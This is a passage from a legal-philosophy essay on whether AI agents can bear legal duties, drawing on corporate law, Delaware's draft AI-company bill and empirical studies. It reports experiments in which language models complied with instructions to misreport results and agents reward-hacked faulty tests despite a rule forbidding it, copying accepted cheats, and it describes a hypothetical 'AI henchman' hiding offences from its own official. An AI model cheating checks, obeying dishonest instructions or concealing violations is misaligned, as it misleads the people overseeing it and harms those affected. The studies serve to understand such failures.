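Legislators fine companies that break the law, but they also try to prevent offenses. They grant charters only for lawful purposes, make directors watch for violations, and remove people who have shown that they can't be trusted. O'Keefe and colleagues think this makes sense because a state cannot easily monitor most of what a company does. They use these measures to argue that developers should have to build AI agents that obey the law.

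O'Keefe and colleagues find the same approach in government. The US Constitution divides power among branches that can block one another, requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and lets Congress remove officials for serious offences. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation generally doesn't employ convicted felons. They conclude that the case for designing AI agents to follow the law is equally strong if the agents come to have similar power and are just as hard to monitor.

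O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the idea of regulating through design from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. A speeding fine threatens a driver with a later penalty, while a speed bump slows the car whether or not the police are watching. Most of the corporate measures are closer to the fine. Courts bar directors and dissolve companies after an offence, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that dissolution enforces a design requirement after the event. The duty from the Caremark case works by threatening directors with a lawsuit. These measures make a company more law-abiding only if the people in it respond by changing how it works.

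The corporate precedent therefore supports putting duties on the people who build and run AI agents. The law could require them to test an agent for illegal behaviour, monitor it and withdraw it if it breaks the law. But the precedent gives much less support to the claim that the agent itself should owe a duty, and it is no evidence that developers know how to give an agent a lasting motive to obey.

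Constitutional government is an awkward precedent for a different reason. James Madison did not expect officials to obey the law reliably, so he wanted them to be able to stop one another. Defending the proposed constitution in 1788, he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". For AI, this would mean having separate monitors watch an agent and requiring several approvals for dangerous actions, instead of relying on the agent's own motives. O'Keefe and colleagues can fairly reply that governments rely on people's character as well as on outside checks, as they do with an oath of office or a soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders.

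The standard proposed for AI agents is also stricter than the one for directors. A director has to make a good-faith effort to detect law-breaking, while O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to comply "rigorously" in high-stakes settings. The stricter standard may be reasonable, because a developer can test a model with thousands of invented temptations before releasing it, and nobody can do this with a board of directors. But a model may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would.

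The precedent shows that legislators need not wait until an artificial actor has caused harm before they regulate how people build and run it. The precedent alone doesn't show that AI agents should be law-following by design. The better the threat of penalties such as fines works, the less urgent it is to regulate design.

### Who pays when a company pays a fine

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, supposedly asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The American law professor John Coffee used the remark as the title of a 1981 article on corporate punishment. Bhargava and Velasquez cite the philosopher Peter Asaro's later chapter on robots, "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn".

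Coffee argued that fines have two serious weaknesses as a way to control companies. He called one the *deterrence trap*. A company can't pay more than it has, so if the chance of detection is low enough, no fine it could afford will outweigh the expected profit. For example, if a factory is worth 40 million euros but would stop dumping its waste only for a fine above 50 million, it can't pay a fine large enough to deter it.

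The other weakness of fines is that they fall on the wrong people. Shareholders lose money, including those who bought their shares after the crime. Workers and customers are also hurt if the company cuts jobs or raises prices. The manager who committed the crime may lose nothing. A manager who expects to be fired soon for missing a sales target has little reason to worry about a fine that his employer might pay years later.

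The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is a well-known example of the damage that convicting a corporation can do to employees who had no part in the offence. In 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded documents about the energy company Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies and soon collapsed. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron's accounts. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

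Coffee's best-known proposal was the *equity fine*, which a company pays in new shares. Suppose a company has 10 million shares worth $10 each, for a total of $100 million. A court orders it to issue 2.5 million new shares to a fund for victims. The company is still worth $100 million but now has 12.5 million shares, so each is worth $8. The fund has received shares worth $20 million, and the old shareholders have lost the same amount. The company keeps its cash, so it has less reason to dismiss workers than it would after a cash fine. A company's shares may also be worth far more than the cash it could raise, so larger penalties are possible, which eases the deterrence trap.

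This does not help innocent shareholders. The New York Central had already raised their complaint with the Supreme Court, which answered in 1909 that the corporation had profited from the crime. That answer is fair to people who held shares while the rebates were bringing in business, but less fair to someone who bought shares the week before the trial. Coffee's proposal assumes that shareholders who lose enough money will make the board control its managers, but in a company with a million small shareholders, each may find it easier to sell than to put pressure on the board.

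Prosecuting managers as well as the company deals with the problem more directly, and the 1909 case shows that both can be prosecuted. But this works only if a manager has committed a crime. If nobody at the fire-door company knew both facts, there may be no individual to convict, and the only remedy may be to correct the company's systems.

### The evidence on deterrence

*What Works?* (2016), by the criminologists Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, is one of the broadest reviews of the evidence. They combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime and sorted the measures against it into four types: laws, punishments, non-punitive actions by regulators, and combinations of these. Most measures had no statistically significant effect on offending when used alone, but combinations reduced it more consistently.

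These results give reason to doubt that a large enough fine will reliably keep companies honest, but they do not prove that fines fail. The review combined studies of quite different offences, and some studies measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation. Fines may also have a real effect that is too small for such studies to detect.

Stronger evidence comes from a natural experiment in California, where the workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. In 2012 the economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the regulator chose at random, these reductions probably weren't due to the inspected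 firms already being more careful. But inspectors both pointed out hazards and issued fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of advice from that of punishment.

Figures on repeat offenders give more reason to doubt that enforcement deters corporations. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. In an older study, from 1949, the criminologist Edwin Sutherland counted 980 decisions by courts and agencies against 70 of the largest American corporations, an average of 14 each over their lifetimes.

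These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Unlike a burglar who offends twice, a bank with 200,000 employees may break the law twice through people who have never met. The American rule counts any employee's crime as the company's, so a very large company would have repeat offences even if its staff were unusually honest. The figures also leave out companies that obeyed the law because they feared a fine, and companies that broke it without being caught.

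A company's second offence is more worrying if new people have committed it in the same jobs, under the same sales targets, because the first fine has then not changed what made the crime attractive. This is one reason American prosecutors sometimes require a company to accept an outside monitor, who spends several years inside it checking whether its procedures have changed.

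## What changes when no human carries out the act

When a court orders a company to clean up a river, people at the company read the order, hire workers and pay them. Every corporation that has obeyed a law has relied on people in roughly this way. An AI system has nobody in it to do these things, so we may learn little about it from the corporate precedent.

### The human-conduct objection

The objection has two premises:

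1. Legislators can command a corporation only by commanding the people in it.
2. An AI system has no people in it.

It follows that the corporate case is no precedent for commanding an AI system.

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have legal duties, but they accept the first premise. They write that the law regulates corporations and states by regulating the humans through whom they act, and that it "always aims its commands at human beings". Even laws that protect animals do so by imposing duties on people. Yet they also cite the invention of corporate personhood as a precedent for their proposal. The two statements are consistent only if the precedent is a limited one, in which legislators gave duties to a new kind of entity that still acted through humans.

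Some corporate duties, like Air France's duty to act on its pilots' reports, may not fall on any particular person. This complicates the first premise but does not refute it, because a person would still have had to take on the work.

The objection also doesn't prove that AI systems cannot have duties. Corporations and states act through humans, but an entity that acts without them might still have duties. However, corporations and states provide little evidence that it can.

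Chesterman's version of the objection is mostly about accountability. Corporations are "aggregations of humans", and we can ultimately trace their decisions to human agents and shareholders. AI systems are artefacts whose actions may be opaque even to their makers. Chesterman warns that if AI systems were persons, engineers could program them to act autonomously and then disclaim control, hiding behind "synthetic fronts". Chesterman would rather treat an algorithm's error like a slip of the pen, which binds the writer.

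The contrast about tracing is overstated. The purchase of the electrocution guard can be traced to the votes of three workers, even though none of them wanted to buy it. The warning about synthetic fronts is sounder, but it applies to letting an AI system take over its developer's liability. A legislature could give an AI agent duties without changing the developer's liability, and O'Keefe and colleagues deny that they want to let developers or users off. The comparison with a pen is poor because an AI agent can read the contract it is signing.

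Neither version says exactly what the people in a company contribute. There are four plausible answers:

- They can refuse an unlawful order.
- They care about penalties, so penalties can change what the company does.
- They understand reasons, and the company understands reasons only because they do.
- They can change the company's aims, so its founders have not fixed its choices.

An AI system might lack some of these and not others, so each needs its own assessment.

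### Constituting an agent and causing one

List agrees that people *constitute* a group agent, such as a company, but typically only *cause* an AI system. When the authorised officers sign a loan agreement, their signing is the company's signing. If an engineer trains a model in March and the model agrees to a contract in June, the engineer's work is an earlier event that helped cause the agreement.

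List thinks this makes it easier to see that the AI system is a separate agent, since nobody can say that the June contract was the act of an engineer who may not have known it was being made. List adds that an AI system might even evolve in an artificial environment without a human designer.

But the distinction also weakens the precedent. A company is made up of people who already have duties of their own. An officer who signs a fraudulent loan agreement for the company commits fraud herself, so her own duty and the company's both give her a legal reason not to sign. A duty placed on an AI system lacks this support. When the system acts alone, people may have designed it or authorised its use, but none of them carried out the act. As an AI system becomes more clearly an agent in its own right, its duties can rely less on anyone else's.

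### Refusing an unlawful order

Because directors need employees, employees have some power over what a company does. O'Keefe and colleagues make the same point about governments. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may not. O'Keefe and colleagues think that replacing these people with AI agents loyal only to their superiors would seriously weaken this safeguard.

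*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people and AI systems carry out requests to cheat. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report the results of die rolls. The payment rose from 1 US cent for a reported one to 6 cents for a reported six, so lying could earn more money. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned more if they followed their instructions. The researchers also gave the instructions to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

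Human and AI agents nearly always obeyed requests to be honest. When asked to cheat as much as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent, while many of the human agents reported honestly and gave up the extra money. In a second experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, which was taxed at 35 per cent, with the proceeds going to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 per cent of the requests for full cheating. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests across the two experiments.

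Many human agents still refused instructions written for a machine, and the machines still complied with instructions written for a human, so the difference in compliance wasn't due to how people phrased their requests.

Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity helped less than a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's request. This is discouraging because a developer can easily add a general reminder to every conversation but can't write a separate prohibition for every possible offence. In a further study, people who chose agents based on their past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An employer who wants an obedient agent may therefore seek one out.

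The experiments have limits. The stakes were a few cents, and misreporting a die roll to a researcher is far less serious than a crime. The human agents were strangers doing a short task, and employees who depend on their jobs might refuse less often. The models are several generations old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current models.

Even so, the results suggest why it matters how many people an order has to pass through. Suppose an illegal scheme needs five employees, who each comply 40 per cent of the time and decide independently. The chance that all five comply is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. For five AI agents that each comply 95 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, if they decide independently, and 95 per cent if they are copies of one model that always decide alike. Real colleagues influence one another, so 1 per cent is too low, but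 they still differ in upbringing, courage and need for the job in ways that copies of a model don't.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

A newer study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), is about agents that break a rule without anyone telling them to. Its 17 experiments used six recent models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. *Reward hacking* here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent that could not finish the task honestly was to refuse by writing "ABORT" and explaining why.

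Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. When the file contained only honest work, 4 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat in it.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. In networks of 256 agents where one planted agent cheated in every round, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

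Objections from honest agents reduced cheating, at least when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if a teammate's cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the system had already marked it as accepted. In another experiment, where the code was unlabelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate did and 2 when two did. Human whistleblowers also find it easier to stop a practice before head office has approved it.

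Unlike the other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against reading this as a ranking of developers, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

These agents faced a programming rule rather than a statute, and nobody had ordered them to break it. People also break rules more readily when they see others doing so, as Vaid points out. The experiments therefore don't show that AI agents are worse than employees at resisting a bad example. They do give reason to doubt that a second agent will reliably stop a violation the first one has started.

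AI models can refuse too, as shown by 84 reports out of 84, a better record than one could expect from any workforce. But the same uniformity could make a compliant model far more dangerous than one compliant clerk. Refusals in a company come from the variety of people it happens to employ, whereas a firm run on copies of one model would have to rely on the model's developer for them.

### Penalties and the people who fear them

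A fine deters a company only if someone in it cares about the penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents would lack fear of personal liability, one of the strongest human reasons for obeying the law. In their example, a prisoner in an American state prison must take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor that stops the medicine, and the prisoner suffers that damage.

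The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute. The state itself is immune, but it will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note. The statute applies only to a "person", so the prisoner can't sue the agent. The state is still immune, and it has no damages to pay on the agent's behalf because the agent owes none. The medical staff are not liable either, because the agent deceived them, so the prisoner has nobody to sue for the same injury.

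Much of this is a fault in American immunity law, and a legislature could fix it by making the state liable for whatever its AI warden does. Compensation would then be straightforward, but deterrence would be harder. A human warden tempted to forge a note has to think about her own career and savings at that moment. With an AI warden, the threat of such losses can influence only the officials who chose it and the company that built it, and they made those decisions months or years earlier.

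That can still be useful, because a state that had to pay for every forged note would have a reason to buy a system that doesn't forge any. But an AI henchman, O'Keefe and colleagues' term for an agent that obeys the law only to keep its principal out of trouble, might hide an offence even from the official it works for, so that the official could honestly deny knowing about it. If a judge ordered the official to stop the practice, the agent would still break the law whenever doing so didn't put the official at risk of contempt.

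The claim about penalties is therefore right about how most corporate duties work. It does not show that an AI system can have no duties, because states have many duties that no court can punish them for breaching. Salib and Goldstein also argue that threats could influence an AI system if it has goals and expects to do better by obeying. The corporate precedent cannot show whether this would work, because every company that courts have threatened has had people who could be frightened.

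### Borrowed understanding

A referee of List's paper suggested that a company's ability to respond to reasons might derive from its members' ability, because the company responds only through them. An AI system has no members from whom it could derive the ability.

List answers that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole can respond to reasons. Different mechanisms could produce that ability, so an AI system would need a different one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the ability requires human parts, but a much weaker defence of the precedent. If humans have done the understanding in every company so far, no company is an example of understanding without humans, and an AI system would be the first.

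Some philosophers think the members must contribute consciousness in particular. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, discusses Stephanie Collins's view that a responsible agent must be able to have a felt awareness that it will do wrong. Collins accepts that a company can be responsible if it has human members with that awareness, but denies that a machine can. Courtenage replies that consciousness is not sufficient for responsibility, because small children are conscious and we don't hold them responsible. Courtenage also argues that consciousness isn't necessary, because we blame and boycott companies that we know are not conscious. This second argument doesn't answer Collins, because every company we boycott has conscious people in it, so the practice doesn't show whether we would be right to blame one that had none.

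Current AI systems at least seem to respond to reasons without asking a person each time. In Vaid's experiments, copying of a cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents were told that an audit had reversed its acceptance. With GPT-4.1, an older model, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent when agents were shown a written admission that the test was faulty. In their written reasoning, agents often gave a teammate's acceptance as their reason for copying.

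That was a bad reason, because the instructions still forbade the cheat. The agents were treating acceptance as permission, as a new employee might after noticing that everyone pads their expenses. An agent can also respond to reasons without understanding them, and its written reasoning may not be what produced its behaviour. Chesterman thinks AI only appears to reason, and compares giving a machine legal standing because it sounds human to giving standing to an eloquent parrot. Unlike a parrot, though, the agents cheated less after hearing about an audit.

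An AI system also got its ability to argue from people, by learning from their writing. This seems no worse than how a child learns. But the system no longer needs the people who wrote the text, whereas a company needs its staff even to answer a letter.

### Design as manipulation

Courtenage's own argument is about control. Suppose Xavier wants Zoe to suffer and can influence Yusuf. If Xavier only limits Yusuf's options, so that Yusuf can spread lies about Zoe or empty her bank account but can't leave her alone, Yusuf may still be responsible for whichever he genuinely wants to do. If Xavier secretly plants in Yusuf the desire to harm Zoe, Yusuf does what he wants but isn't responsible, because the desire came from Xavier. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this second kind of control *covert nonconstraining control*.

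Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like planting a desire in someone. A machine exists to achieve somebody's goal, and to ensure that it does, its designers have to determine what it seeks and how it chooses. A facial-recognition program that flags likely liars can't disagree with the method and decide to stop. On this view, a machine is always excused from blame for what it does.

Courtenage argues that companies are not excused in the same way, although people design them too, because they consist of people whose wills lie outside the design. A board whose members have come to care about rivers can adopt an environmental policy that the founders would never have expected. Manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and a company's members keep it from being total. A machine's users and engineers can also revise it, but they are not part of it, so their freedom doesn't make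 the machine free.

Courtenage considers two ways a machine might form intentions that don't come from its designers. It could choose partly at random, but random choice is not intention, and the designers would have decided to include the randomness. It could rewrite its own code, but it would judge every change by the standards its designers gave it.

A third suggestion is that engineers give a robot the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. Courtenage concedes that the influence of such a "weak design" might fall below some threshold, as a good teacher's influence on a student does, and that the robot might then be free enough to be responsible. Courtenage doesn't say where the threshold lies.

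The argument is most persuasive for the kind of machine Courtenage had in mind in 2023, one with a narrow, specific goal. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose model, whose developers trained it on an enormous range of human writing and can't be sure what it will do. Vaid's agents broke a rule in their instructions, so their design didn't give users the assurance that Courtenage thinks design provides. But departing from its designers' wishes doesn't make a system free, just as a brainwashing that goes wrong may leave its victim with desires that nobody chose, including the victim.

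The exemption for companies is also weaker than it looks, because a company whose founder controls every vote may have about as little freedom as the facial-recognition program.

The argument is also hard to use against duties, because manipulation may excuse a breach, as a stroke excuses a driver who runs a red light, but it doesn't remove the duty. If Courtenage is right, AI systems would not be responsible for their breaches, but they could still have legal duties, and engineers could still design them to fulfil those duties.

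### Replacing a hundred people one at a time

A hypothetical firm of 100 people prepares customs declarations for importers. It has 70 clerks who enter the price of each shipment, 20 checkers who compare the entries with the invoices, nine managers, and a director who owns the firm. To attract customers, the director orders everyone to commit a crime by declaring goods at half their real price so that importers pay less duty.

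Suppose the firm replaces its people with AI agents, one at a time, starting with the clerks and ending with the director. The agents do as they are told. In the last row, the owner has retired and left an agent in charge, and the agent has kept the policy because it brings in business. The example assumes that the law allows this.

| People left | Who can refuse | Who can testify | Whom a court can bar from running a firm | Whom it can jail |
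|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | everyone | anyone who saw the order or the invoices | the director and managers | anyone who knowingly took part |
| 99 | everyone except the agent that replaced one clerk | the remaining staff who saw them | the director and managers | anyone who knowingly took part |
| 30 (no clerks) | checkers, managers, director | the same 30 people | the director and managers | those who passed on the order or knowingly approved false entries |
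| 10 (no checkers) | managers, director | the same ten people | the director and managers | those who gave or passed on the order |
| 1 | the director, who gave the order | the director, who may refuse to incriminate herself | the director | the director, if prosecutors can prove she gave the order |
| 0 | nobody | nobody | nobody who still works there | nobody who still works there |

The firm's legal duty to declare the real price is the same in every row. The firm keeps its name, licence and bank account, so a court could still fine it or close it down. Replacing one clerk can't end a company's duty, and neither can replacing one more, so it seems right that the duty survives in the last row as a matter of legal form. But by then the 100 people in the first row who might have made the firm fulfil its duty have been replaced, so whether it does so depends on the agents.

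Replacing the 20 checkers may matter more than replacing the 70 clerks, because the checkers' job was to notice false entries. The order of replacement matters too. If the firm had replaced its director first and kept the other 99 people, nearly everyone who could refuse would still be there.

The second-to-last row is a problem even though a human is still in charge. The director doesn't have to order a crime if she can tell the agents to win more customers and not ask how. Köbis and colleagues tested something similar with 597 people and the same die-roll task. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, about 75 per cent were. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were. A human clerk told only to win customers would have to decide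 for herself to falsify a price, and might refuse. If agents replace the clerks, perhaps nobody has to make that decision consciously.

AI agents also leave records, which the table doesn't include. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A complete log of every instruction would be better evidence than a frightened clerk's memory. But replacing the clerk removes someone who could go to the police, and the log's owner may be able to delete it.

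If the firm's agents instead refused to enter false prices and reported the order to the customs office, the first column would be full, and the second might be too. A court could also impose something like a bar on an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues would exclude agents from certain government jobs unless someone has demonstrated that they rigorously follow the law. Jail has no similar equivalent for agents. Engineers may therefore be able to replace much of what the staff did to keep the firm honest, but only by building it into the agents beforehand, which nobody has to do when hiring a clerk.

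### Agents that can read the law

An AI agent may be a better subject of legal duties than a company in one respect, because it can read the statute itself. A company relies on an employee or a lawyer to read it, and the rest of the staff then have to be told and may misunderstand or forget. Much of what goes wrong in companies goes wrong at this stage. In the ferry disaster, for example, the law was already clear enough about closing the bow doors, and the failure was inside the company.

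According to O'Keefe and colleagues, legal scholars used to assume that engineers would have to translate a few legal rules into computer code before a machine could follow them. This might work for a speed limit, but hardly for a duty to take reasonable care. Language models, however, can reason about the text of a law as it stands. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to be able to find the laws that apply to a task, keep up with amendments and consult a lawyer when a case is hard.

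*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an infrastructure for doing this at the moment an agent acts. A register would tie each AI system to at least one identified legal person. Software would then check the system's acts against the terms that govern it, which could include the statutes, regulations and court decisions in force at that time. If a government banned a chemical at noon, the software would check an agent's one o'clock supply order against the ban, even if nobody at the agent's company had heard of it.

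Blycha and colleagues treat the AI system as an object and hold a legal person responsible for it. Their proposal is therefore closer to Chesterman's position than to O'Keefe and colleagues'. It also suggests that the law could guide an agent's conduct directly even if the agent has no duties of its own. Blycha and colleagues describe an architecture but leave its empirical validation open.

An AI agent may break a rule even after reading it. Vaid's agents had the rule against cheating at the end of their instructions, and most of them broke it once they had seen a cheat accepted. An agent may also misread a law, and if thousands of copies share the misreading, they will all break the law in the same way at the same time. But engineers can correct a shared mistake in all the copies at once, while a company whose staff have misunderstood a regulation has to retrain them one by one.

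## Companies managed by AI agents

Since April 2026 an AI agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Luna decides on stock and prices and hires human employees (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). A company that owns a shop has the same duties as any other retailer, whoever or whatever manages the shop. If such a shop sold a dangerous toy, we could therefore conclude that the company had broken a duty without needing a theory of machine responsibility.

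An AI system that runs a company can end up carrying out the company's duties even if no legislator has given duties to AI. Whether the system resembles a company then matters little. The practical questions are who owns the company, who has to keep it within the law, and who pays when it does harm.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that American law may already let software control a company that nobody owns. His argument relies on the *limited liability company* (LLC), a business whose owners, called members, can set almost all of its rules in an *operating agreement*. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but LLC statutes generally do not require a human manager.

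Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A woman forms an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers the program and the computers it runs on to the company.
4. She resigns as a member.

The company now has no members, but its agreement still specifies whose decisions it follows. Although the program is not a legal person, it can in effect own a house or sign a lease, because the company can do both and the program decides what the company does.

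Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC statutes, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that an operating agreement can override, because the act does not list it among the rules an agreement cannot change. If a court disagreed, two LLCs could own each other, so that each always had a member.

The uniform act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is doubtful that one can survive without members. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not read the statutes so literally, because legislators wrote them for businesses that people own. The 90 days seem meant to give a dead owner's heirs time to take over, which hardly suits a company that is never supposed to have an owner again. These objections are strong against the company with no members but weaker against two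 companies that own each other, because companies routinely own other companies.

If Bayern is right, software can control companies only because legislators have not forbidden it, and they could amend the statutes. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki doubted that they would, because states compete for the fees that companies pay to register, and a company registered in the most permissive state can do business in the others.

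John Nay, the founder of the company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* with a conclusion similar to Bayern's. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, recall the essay's claim that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. They want Delaware to register companies managed by AI agents openly, under supervision.

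### Delaware's draft law

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a new kind of business, the *Artificial Intelligence Company* (AIC), and a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which a regulator waives some rules. Applicants could ask a state committee to exempt them from particular Delaware rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. The agency in charge of a rule could veto an exemption from it.

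An AIC must have exactly one owner. The owner can be a person or a company registered in Delaware, though only companies may apply to join the trial. An owner that dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt stops being the owner, and an AIC without an owner must close, whatever its operating agreement says. This blocks Bayern's method and would also prevent the situation Leibo and colleagues imagine, in which an AI system keeps trading for years after its owner's death. One AIC cannot own another, but the draft does not expressly require a human at the top of the ownership chain. An AIC could perhaps own an ordinary LLC that in turn owned the AIC, unless the committee refused to allow it.

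The owner appoints an AI agent as manager, and the agent runs the business "without routine human supervision". An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking and must file a statement describing its business. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware in June 2026 that an AIC could do anything a company can do. When a reporter asked about running a small nuclear power plant, he said he did not believe a company would do that in the real world. Under the draft, only the owner may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, although Zeberkiewicz included filing lawsuits among the things an AI agent could do, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe an AIC as suing at its agent's direction.

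The manager must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The draft also uses presumptions to avoid the debate about whether a machine can know or intend anything. A court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. If one agent managed the fire-door company and had both the failed test and the delivery list in its files, the company could not easily claim that it didn't know it was sending dangerous doors to a hospital.

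A court would also presume that the agent intended any result an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. This is harsher than the usual rule for people, under which a human manager who overlooks an obvious danger is normally considered careless rather than assumed to have wanted the accident. The presumption blurs the line between carelessness and intention that the official guide to Australia's criminal code tries to preserve for companies. The word "presumed" suggests that an AIC could offer evidence to the contrary, but the draft doesn't explain what evidence would count.

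The owner has to put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized" and add more when necessary. The company must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State sets.

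Before dealing with a *counterparty*, an AIC must disclose who owns it, that the owner has a liability shield, that the state does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. The draft allows tests only with counterparties, which it defines as entities, and it excludes individuals from the meaning of "entity". Taken literally, this means that an AIC could not sell to individual shoppers, so a shop like Luna's would not qualify. The disclosures would in any case not help people who never deal with the AIC, such as a pedestrian run over by its delivery van.

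The Secretary of State can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its owner has broken the law or is about to. This is much faster than dissolving an ordinary company. The owner can appeal to the committee, whose members include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, but cannot appeal the committee's decision. Each applicant must swear that it can shut down its agent.

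A test may last 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, and the whole act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. If an AIC has taken on longer commitments, such as a thirty-year agreement to run a town's water pumps, its owner must keep fulfilling them or find someone else who will.

The main duties fall as follows.

| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Manage the company in line with the act and the operating agreement | the AI manager |
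| Keep a signed record of actions | the AI manager and the owner, each for its own actions |
| Make disclosures to counterparties | the AIC |
| Pay the company's debts and damages | the AIC |
| Keep the AIC adequately capitalised | the owner |
| Act with loyalty and care towards the AIC | the owner |
| Report harmful incidents and obey every law the committee has not waived | the owner |
| Manage the company if it has no AI manager, and appoint a new one within 30 days | the owner |

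The AI manager would therefore have legal duties in its own name but no rights. The draft contains no penalty for a manager that neglects its duties, though the owner can replace the manager and the state can close the company. An agent that reads its operating agreement may well follow it anyway, so the duties may have some effect, unlike a duty imposed on a tree.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe it duties of loyalty and care, and the judge in Massey took these to forbid knowingly breaking the law. The draft gives these duties to the owner and does not mention them for the AI manager, though courts might use general principles of law to fill the gap. The draft relies on records, cash and an off switch, and does not require anyone to show that the agent is disposed to obey the law, which O'Keefe and colleagues would put first.

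### Doubts about the liability shield

Quinn reported that on 19 November 2026 the bill was still a draft and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor about the draft on 26 October, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

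The question about industry is fair, since Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework. The state has a financial interest too. Taxes and fees on companies bring in about a third of its revenue, each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez has described a new type of company as a "huge benefit" to that revenue. This is the kind of incentive LoPucki had in mind, though it does not make the proposal a bad one.

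Most criticism concerns the shield, under which an owner is not liable for an AIC's debts just because it is the owner. The owner is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, which the draft defines to include violations the owner should have known about. It is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. If the AIC lacked adequate capital when it did the harm, a victim can also argue that the AIC was merely the owner's instrument. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield appeared too generous and lacked a well-developed justification.

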